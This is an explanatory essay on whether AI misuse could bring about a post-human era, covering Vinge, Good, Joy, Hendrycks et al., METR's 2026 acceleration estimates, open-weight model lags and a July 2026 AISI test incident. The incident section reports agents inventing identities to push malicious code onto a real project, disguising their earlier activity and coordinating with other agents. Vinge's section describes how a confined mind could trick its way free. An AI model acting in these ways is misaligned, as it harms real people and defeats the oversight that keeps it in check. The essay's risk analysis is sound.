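# The post-human era and the argument that misuse of AI could bring it about

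## The post-human era in Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper

A post-human era is a time when beings other than present-day humans are the most capable agents on Earth and decide what happens there. These successors to humanity might be AI systems, uploads (human minds run as software), or people so changed by technology that today's humans could not keep up with them. Humans could die out in such an era, or they could survive with little say over events.

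The phrase "post-human era" became known through Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper *The Coming Technological Singularity*, subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, prepared it for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He called this turning point the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world no longer work.

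In Vinge's account, superhuman intelligence results from ordinary competition among scientists, firms and governments, without anyone misusing AI. More recent writers have asked whether such misuse could bring about a post-human era.

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge described four ways that an intellect greater than any human's could arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Most of the controversy in 1993 was over whether a machine could match human intelligence, and he thought that if one could, people would soon build more intelligent ones. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect.

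Only the AI route leaves humans out of the new intellect. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as Intelligence Amplification, and he suspected they were a much easier route than AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He guessed that, even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test. He suggested allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments. He also thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

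Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he gave up that hope. An informal reviewer told him that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person.

All the routes except biology depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

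He also described how he could be wrong. At an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants estimated that machines would match the raw processing power of a brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of matching it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful machines but no further progress.

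### Why the human era would end soon afterwards

Vinge's argument that a superhuman intellect would end the human era rests on speed. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each change in the world. Humans can work through a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intellect would run such simulations much faster still. Vinge concluded that the gap between it and humans would be as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Such an intellect would also speed up the creation of even more intelligent entities, each taking less time to make than the last.

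Vinge took the idea of this runaway from the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 article he quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. (The usual word today is superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field.) Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

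Vinge accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but rejected the condition that the ultraintelligent machine be docile. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The explosion would make the machine the most capable agent, but the machine would be in charge only if human control failed. If it stayed docile, humans would still decide what happens, and the world, however strange, would not be post-human in the sense used here.

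The timing is the weaker part of the argument. Vinge thought the Post-Human era might begin a month or two after the breakthrough, or even a day or two, but admitted that he had only analogies to support this. Good's reasoning establishes that a better designer can design better machines, but not how quickly. If each improvement takes more work to find than the one before, the process could be slow or eventually stop.

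### Competition, confinement and built-in rules

Vinge thought people could not prevent the post-human era by deciding against it. He argued that every advance in automation gives whoever has it an advantage in business, war or even art, and that this advantage is so large that somebody will always want to take the next step. A law or custom forbidding such advances therefore stops only those who obey it, and "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He held that this would be true even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

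This argument is in some tension with Vinge's remark about rabbits. If nobody can use a superhuman machine as a tool, then winning the race to build one is no advantage, and a government that understood this would have a reason to stay out. The two can be reconciled because Vinge speaks of *every* advance in automation. Each step before the last gives its builders an advantage, they cannot be sure which step is the last, and he expected the precipitating event to surprise even the researchers involved. Whether an agreement could hold then depends on practical matters he does not discuss, such as whether the parties could detect cheating in time.

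The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming and that they threatened the human status quo. But he argued that people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their output, and use it safely.

Vinge offered a thought experiment against physical confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and each second the masters spent reading a message would give the prisoner more than eleven days to plan the next one. Vinge called a mind like this, human but faster, "weak superhumanity".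 He thought "strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's mind however fast the dog's mind runs.

The experiment applies most strongly to advice that people must take on trust. It applies less to results they can check without trusting the machine, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program verifies line by line. A confined machine that gave out only such results would be much safer but also much less useful, and its owners would be under pressure to ask it for more.

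Vinge's objection to building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, rests on the same competitive pressure. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than one without them. Competitors would then prefer the more dangerous kind, and people who accepted the rules would lose to people who didn't. He did not claim that safe rules are impossible to write. His objection would therefore fail if some authority could impose the same rules on everyone, or if a well-behaved machine turned out to be more useful.

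If Vinge is right that competition makes a post-human era inevitable, someone who misuses AI can at most bring it sooner or make it worse. If he is wrong and people are able to hold back, a single person or group that refuses to could bring about an era that would otherwise not happen. Vinge thought people could influence even an inevitable post-human era. He called humans "the initiators" and wrote that they have some freedom to set the initial conditions, although, as with starting an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

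### Extinction and the other outcomes

Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad" and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He also paraphrased a remark by Drexler about nanotechnology, without giving a reference. Drexler's point was that governments with such capable machines might decide they no longer needed citizens.

The remark is a joke, but it contains an argument. Governments have depended on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gives people some hold over their rulers. Machines that supplied all three would end this dependence. But in Drexler's version the rulers are still human. If officials discarded their citizens and went on commanding the machines, they would have done something monstrous, but a post-human era would begin only if the machines also took over the officials' decisions.

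Vinge then suggested that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility", and asked the reader to think of the different ways people treat animals. He wrote that superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components in devices or as subordinate parts of a larger intellect. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like humans, but so single-minded that people of his time would have considered them mentally ill. None of them would need to be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human. He gave no argument that this would be worse than extinction, and seems to have expected readers to feel that it would be.

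In Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Immortality would be possible. Even this case made Vinge uneasy. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop more than a person. To avoid this, it would have to grow so much that it might feel no kinship with the mind it started as. Minds that could copy themselves, merge and share thoughts at very high bandwidth would also have little use for the idea of a separate self. Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

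### Posthumans, misuse and other terms

Vinge wrote about an era and gave no test for whether a particular being is posthuman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied one. Bostrom, in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, which is a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

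- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as those for music, humour and mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

Under Bostrom's definition, a being needs only one capacity far beyond the current human maximum to count as posthuman. A person who stayed vigorous for several centuries but thought no better than anyone alive today would qualify. So would a machine with vastly superior cognition, since Bostrom allows for newly made posthumans as well as altered humans. Posthumans could therefore exist without a post-human era. For example, a few thousand very long-lived people in a world that otherwise ran as before would not determine what happens on Earth.

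Bostrom also warned that the word "posthuman" often causes more confusion than clarity, and noted that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles had used it in 1999 for a completely different concept. In critical theory, posthumanism challenges the idea of "the human", particularly the picture of a self-contained, rational subject who stands apart from animals and machines. Scholars who take that view are reinterpreting existing people, not predicting that anything will replace them, so their subject is separate from the post-human era in Vinge's sense.

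The terms "misuse" and "misalignment" describe the causes of a disaster rather than its results. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do serious harm or to take power illegitimately. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend. A single event can involve both, as when an attacker releases a destructive system and then loses control of it.

Extinction is the death of every biological human, though writers differ on whether the word still applies when successors remain. Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. People can survive it, and it does not require an attack. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how it could build up from many ordinary decisions to rely on AI. None of these terms means the same as a post-human era. For example, a plague that killed everyone and left no capable machines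 behind would be extinction with no successor.

### The 2005–2030 window in late 2026

About four years of Vinge's window remain. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, which is close to Good's feedback loop. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

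They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier rate was underestimated or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), adds that the assessors found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

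Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Only part of Good's loop is running. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". Vinge expected a greater-than-human intellect to arrive first and the runaway to follow from it, but at Anthropic the acceleration has begun with systems that still need people for the most important work.

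In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tries to work out what a doubling in the growth rate of AI capability implies. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, their progress must triple for the total growth rate to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

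Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute does not speed up, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times. If better AI keeps speeding up research and that research keeps improving AI, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

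The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If she had started with 1.4, the figure for all developers, instead of two, and still assumed that algorithms supplied half the earlier growth, the same steps would have given a labour uplift of about three before her final adjustment.

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's tests of public models, which included open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found no useful evaluations among the new AI evaluations that the models designed, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where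 a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way, and Good's machine would have to be better than people at making that choice too.

If the doubled pace held, the four years to the end of 2030 would bring roughly eight years of progress at the old rate. Vinge's outer date is therefore a serious possibility, and would be likely if judgement improved as fast as coding has.

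Vinge's claim that nobody can stop the process is harder to test. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that on 12 September 2026, while METR's staff were working inside Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei called in an essay for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Most of the acceleration that METR measured came before the essay, so we cannot judge from the figures whether the call had any effect. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid speeding up other developers, but a company might do that either to protect its lead or to slow the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), finds the assessment grim but still thinks that the laboratories could choose to stop or that others could stop them, and Vinge's argument rules out both.

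## ChaosGPT and the argument that misuse could end the human era

In Vinge's account, the human era could end without anyone wanting it to. In April 2023, somebody told an AI program called ChaosGPT to end it, though perhaps not seriously. The program did no harm, but in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) took it as a warning about what more advanced agents could do with the same instructions.

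### What ChaosGPT was and why it failed

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that turned a language model into an agent. A language model by itself answers a prompt and stops. Auto-GPT kept the model working towards a goal by having it write its own prompts. The model proposed a step, the program carried it out and returned the result, and the model proposed another. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the original program's job was to develop and carry out a business idea. The modified version could browse the web, read and save files, run code and talk to other agents. Its user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality.

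Accounts differ on which model ChaosGPT used. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, while The Decoder reports that it was the older and weaker GPT-3.5. If The Decoder is right, the episode is even weaker evidence of what the best AI of 2023 could do.

The first video of ChaosGPT at work appeared on YouTube on 5 April 2023 and drew more than 119,000 views, according to Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet culture. The agent researched nuclear weapons, tried but failed to recruit other AI tools, and posted on Twitter, where, according to Futurism, it was trying to win support for its cause.

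Hendrycks and colleagues attribute ChaosGPT's failure to its inability to make workable long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. It could find web pages about nuclear weapons, but nothing it could do from a browser brought it closer to obtaining one.

The episode is weak evidence that anyone wanted humanity destroyed. The user ran the program for a public audience, and The Decoder suggested readers might find it macabre or entertaining. But if the agent were capable enough, running it as a joke would be as dangerous as running it with the intent to destroy humanity. The argument that misuse could end the human era therefore covers people who would only risk that outcome as well as those who want it.

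### The premises of the misuse argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI will be able to end human predominance.
2. Someone with access to such AI will want to use it that way, or will take the risk.
3. Defences will not stop every attempt.
4. Something capable will be left to succeed humanity.

The first three conditions lead to a disaster, and the fourth turns that disaster into the start of a post-human era. Many attacks, such as a plague, would not meet the fourth condition. ChaosGPT's goals did, because an immortal program with global dominance would be a successor to humanity.

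In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein analyse a shorter argument with two steps: AI systems become extremely powerful, and then they destroy humanity. The second step depends on how the systems behave, so it would fail if developers learned to make AI that reliably does what people ask. The misuse argument would still apply, because such AI would also do what attackers ask.

The misuse argument would also hold if Vinge was right that nobody can use a superhuman machine as a tool, because an attacker does not need to stay in control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that releasing a powerful rogue AI could cause mass destruction even if nobody had told it to harm people.

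The premises do not establish that the people willing to misuse such an AI would be able to do so. If the only AI that could end human predominance were confined to the data centres of a few companies, most people who wanted to misuse it would not have access to it. How fast dangerous abilities spread is therefore as important as how soon they arrive.

### Bill Joy on "extreme individuals"

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy (2000) made an early case that dangerous technologies would spread. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with three twenty-first-century technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale work. The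 new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. They were also harder to keep secret than the work of a government laboratory, because companies were developing them for profit.

Joy added that the products of these technologies could copy themselves, so a single organism or machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He called the combination "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

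Joy also feared that humans would have successors. He expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot, and worried that his own work might help to create "the technology that may replace our species". But he mostly treated replacement and misuse as separate dangers. He described replacement as the result of ordinary progress in robotics, as robots outcompeted people or people moved their minds into machines. His examples of misuse were attacks with plagues and runaway nanomachines. He warned that such nanomachines might obliterate life and still not be worth having, which would make them poor candidates for a successor. Joy therefore argued for something like the first three premises, but his examples of misuse do not satisfy the fourth.

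Joy defends the third premise by arguing that shields against these technologies would be as dangerous as the technologies themselves. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attacking the living world. That is a reasonable worry about a swarm of machines that hunt other machines. Joy then extended it, with hardly any further argument, to robotics and genetic engineering, where it is less convincing because many defences, such as repairing a software flaw, are not weapons.

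Joy thought shields would fail, so he wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, which he called relinquishment. His model was the United States' decision to abandon its biological weapons. By his account, the government had realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them, so developing them would arm terrorists and hostile states. Vinge would have answered that somebody else would do the research. Joy accepted that checking compliance would be hard, especially for research with commercial uses, but he did not think it impossible.

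Some of Joy's forecasts were wrong. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, would quite likely come within twenty years, but it did not. AI has moved closer to what he described, although training a leading model still takes huge data centres, much as a twentieth-century weapons programme needed large facilities. Once a model has been trained, copying it takes very few resources.

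### Bottom-up and top-down misuse

Twenty-three years later, Hendrycks and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI and described in much more detail who might misuse it. They distinguished bottom-up misuse, in which individuals or small groups cause a disaster, from top-down misuse, in which governments or companies use AI to entrench their own power, in the extreme case by seizing it permanently.

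They list several motives for bottom-up misuse. Some people simply want to do harm. Others may want revenge after automation destroys their livelihoods. Some think AI should develop as fast as possible without restriction, and some even think AI is humanity's proper heir, as Google co-founder Larry Page and AI scientist Richard Sutton do. Others may grow so attached to a chatbot that they demand autonomy for it.

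Hendrycks and colleagues say that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population, but very few of those people ever try to kill strangers, let alone everyone. Their better evidence is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, an organised group that had the motive the second premise requires. It released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, which fell far short of the cult's aim. The misuse argument depends on AI making such a group capable of achieving that aim.

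Recklessness may be more common than malice. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine several research teams, each able to publish an AI system that would speed up biology but might also help someone make a weapon. If even one team judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, it can publish, however cautious the others are. For example, if each of twenty teams independently has a 5% chance of misjudging the risks, the chance that at least one publishes is 64%.

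The two kinds of misuse are connected. Governments that fear bottom-up misuse may impose intense surveillance and restrict powerful AI to a trusted few. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this could easily go too far and help a totalitarian regime take hold.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Hendrycks and colleagues write that when many people have a dangerous technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". The calculation for the twenty research teams also applies to much larger groups.

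Let *p* be the chance that one particular person causes the disaster in a given year, and let *N* be the number of people who have the means. The chance that this person does not cause it is 1 − *p*. If everyone acts independently, the chance that nobody causes it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one person does is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose *p* is one in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. With *N* at 30,000, the formula gives a chance of about 3% a year. If AI raised the number of people, the chance would pass 50% at roughly 693,000 and reach about 95% at three million.

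Hendrycks and colleagues say that the risk of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people who could make one. This is nearly exact when the risk is small, but it becomes less accurate as the risk grows, because no probability can exceed 100%. In this example, multiplying the number of people by 100 multiplies the risk by only about 32.

One in a million is only an illustration, and nobody has measured *p*. The value of *p* combines the chances that a person wants the disaster or would risk it, that they try during the year, and that the attempt succeeds. It also depends heavily on the disaster. Someone is far more likely to use AI to kill a dozen people than to end human predominance, so a value of *p* that suits the first can't be used for the second.

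The formula assumes that people succeed or fail independently, that *p* is the same for all of them, and that no new defence lowers *p*. The table below gives the yearly risk when each assumption in turn is false.

| Assumption | 30,000 people | 300,000 people | 3 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Success depends on a weakness that may not exist | 2.6% | 9.5% | 10% |
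| Everyone after the first 30,000 is a hundredth as dangerous | 3% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| New defences stop 99% of attempts that would have succeeded | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

The second row drops the assumption that people's chances of success are independent. It assumes a one-in-ten chance that civilisation has some hidden weakness, which would give each person a ten-in-a-million chance of success. Without that weakness, nobody can succeed. The average chance per person is still one in a million, but the total risk can never exceed 10%, however many people try and for however many years. Attackers who all rely on the same few AI models could be in this position, because a single flaw would help all of them and repairing it would stop them all. With only 30,000 people the change hardly matters, so dependence mainly lowers the estimate for three million. People can also influence each other in ways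 that raise the risk, for instance if news of one attack inspires others.

The third row drops the assumption that everyone is equally dangerous. If a beginner with an AI assistant is much less likely to succeed than the first 30,000 people, who are experts, most of the increase disappears. But the wider group could also be more dangerous per person, because experts have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd, and a wider group could include more people with a grudge. Better AI would also raise *p* for everyone, including experts.

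The last row adds defences that stop 99 out of every 100 attempts that would have succeeded, which brings the yearly risk when three million people have the means back down to 3%. Even then, a steady 3% a year adds up to 26% over a decade. Defences would have to keep improving, or the number of people with the means would have to fall. Joy's relinquishment is meant to reduce that number, and so is the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to keep the most dangerous models behind controlled services that check who their customers are.

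Experience can also correct the estimate. If three million people had the means and *p* really were one in a million, the chance of a year without disaster would be only 5%, and the chance of two such years in a row would be 0.25%. A few years without disaster would therefore be strong evidence that *p* was lower. They would be weaker evidence about a disaster that killed everyone, since only survivors can look back and count the years.

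### How quickly AI spreads

By late 2026, part of *N* depends on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. Once the weights are public, developers can do none of this, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on machines that no one else can monitor.

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

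The delay is longer for hacking, which is more relevant to an attack. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, had reported four to seven months that July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025.

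AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One network required a 32-step attack on about twenty computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. The open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Safeguards and cost barely hindered the testers. A long run on one of the networks cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

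If these delays persist, the first AI able to end human predominance would be limited to a few companies for less than a year before anyone with enough hardware could run something similar. Hardware might not be a great obstacle for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI within a year. But a developer has to choose to publish the weights each time and might hold back a plainly dangerous model, or a government might forbid its release. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

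### The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute

An accident during one of AISI's tests shows how far agents have come since ChaosGPT. AISI had asked seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. To test the limits of their abilities, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

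According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

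Hendrycks and colleagues had said that ChaosGPT could not plan for the long term, hack computers, or survive and spread. The agents at AISI planned much better, working for several days and changing approach when they met an obstacle. Their most serious attempts to hack real targets failed, but AISI writes that several nearly succeeded. The incident provides little evidence about survival, because no agent tried to break out of its test environment and AISI shut everything down within an hour of the alert. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so their attempts were not independent in the way that the many-actors formula assumes.

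No person ordered any of this, so the incident is closer to misalignment than to misuse and is no evidence that someone would want such an attack. It is relevant to misuse because it shows what the agents could do. AISI stressed that the public cannot buy the models in the configuration it tested, and at the time of its report it could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. But a person who downloads an open-weight model can also connect it to the internet and remove its safeguards. Once an open model is as capable as Mythos 5, an attacker could use it to do the same things deliberately.

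The incident gives mixed evidence for the third premise. Every serious attempt failed, and ordinary caution stopped some of them. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. But the activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through general monitoring not built to watch the test. AISI concluded that safety had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

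### Whether defenders can keep their lead

Defenders will have stronger models than attackers, and more computing power to run them on. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed systems, before attackers have anything as good. A government or a large company can also run many more copies of a model than a small group. If someone released a rogue AI based on an open model, it would face many AI systems several months ahead of it.

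Faster progress could make this advantage larger. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models now improve twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, a four-month delay means roughly twice as large a difference in ability. But defenders still have only four months, and companies and public services may not be able to repair their systems any faster than before.

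Slow repairs can cancel out a lead in AI. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The published fixes gave the model enough information to work out how to exploit the flaws. An attacker could therefore succeed without a better model than the defender's, as long as the attack was ready before the update reached users. This gives some support to Joy's suspicion that defences can create dangers of their own, even though repairing software attacks nobody.

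The months-long lead would also disappear if someone stole a leading model, although the thief would still need a great deal of computing power to run it on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues count theft and accidental leaks among the main risks from AI companies.

Even so, the defenders' case is much stronger against the end of the human era than against smaller disasters. One person may be able to break into a hospital's computers, but an attacker trying to end human predominance would have to get past many successive defences while billions of people and most of the world's AI worked against them. If the attack has ten stages and the defenders have an even chance of stopping it at each, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The defenders' advantage shrinks if the attack spreads faster than anyone can respond, or if a single weakness lets the attacker through every stage.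 Defences will certainly miss some attempts, as the third premise says, but the conclusion follows only if one of those attempts ends human predominance. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that this is likely with present AI.

Defenders keep this advantage only while the best models remain in few hands, and those few people are then the best placed for top-down misuse. Secrecy reduces the number of possible attackers but makes each remaining one more powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues would put the most dangerous systems, if they exist at all, under a democratically accountable body, with strong checks on those who control them. Such a body would need to be hard to capture, since anyone who took it over would have better AI than everybody who might resist.

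## Attackers who want no humans left

The misuse argument depends on there being people who would end human life if they could. Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 and a bomber in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 both nearly fit that description, but neither was anywhere near having the means.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1984, Shoko Asahara founded a yoga school in Tokyo that later became Aum Shinrikyo. By the mid-1990s he had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, more in Russia, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He taught that a final war was near. He also taught that killing people with bad karma could benefit their souls, which let his followers think of murder as a kindness.

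Asahara expected Aum's members to survive the war and build a new society, so he did not want everyone dead and had a reason to avoid any weapon that would kill everyone. The subway attack of March 1995 also had a narrower purpose, which was to disrupt a police raid that Aum's leaders had learned was imminent. Their belief in a coming apocalypse explains their weapons programme better than it explains the timing of the attack.

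Aum had money, trained scientists and about five years with little interference from the police. Its members tried several times to spread biological agents and, as far as anyone knows, harmed no one. Scientists later identified the anthrax they had released as a harmless strain that vets use to vaccinate animals. The cult's nerve gas attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in Tokyo, but the factory it built to produce the gas in bulk never worked properly.

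Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, attributed much of the difference to hands-on skill. Aum's leading chemist was good at laboratory work, but its leading biologist lacked the practical experience his task required. Such skill is called tacit knowledge because people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. The recent trials mainly test whether AI can replace it.

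### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and died in the explosion. In June 2025 the Justice Department summarised an affidavit filed in federal court in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which attributes the attack to a "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". This ideology holds that nobody should be born without consenting and that non-existence is best.

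Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. Pro-mortalists also hold that people already alive would be better off dead. Few antinatalists agree. David Benatar, the best-known philosopher among them, argues that death itself harms the person who dies.

Bartkus destroyed the clinic's building and killed himself in the explosion, but no one else died. Officials called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California, according to AP's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*. The clinic was closed and no embryos were damaged. The Long Beach Post reports that four bystanders went to hospital and later went home.

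AI had a small part in the preparations. Records show that in January 2025, almost four months before the attack, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions. They do not show that the answers gave him anything he couldn't have found with a search engine. Terrorists had built bombs of the same kind decades before chatbots existed.

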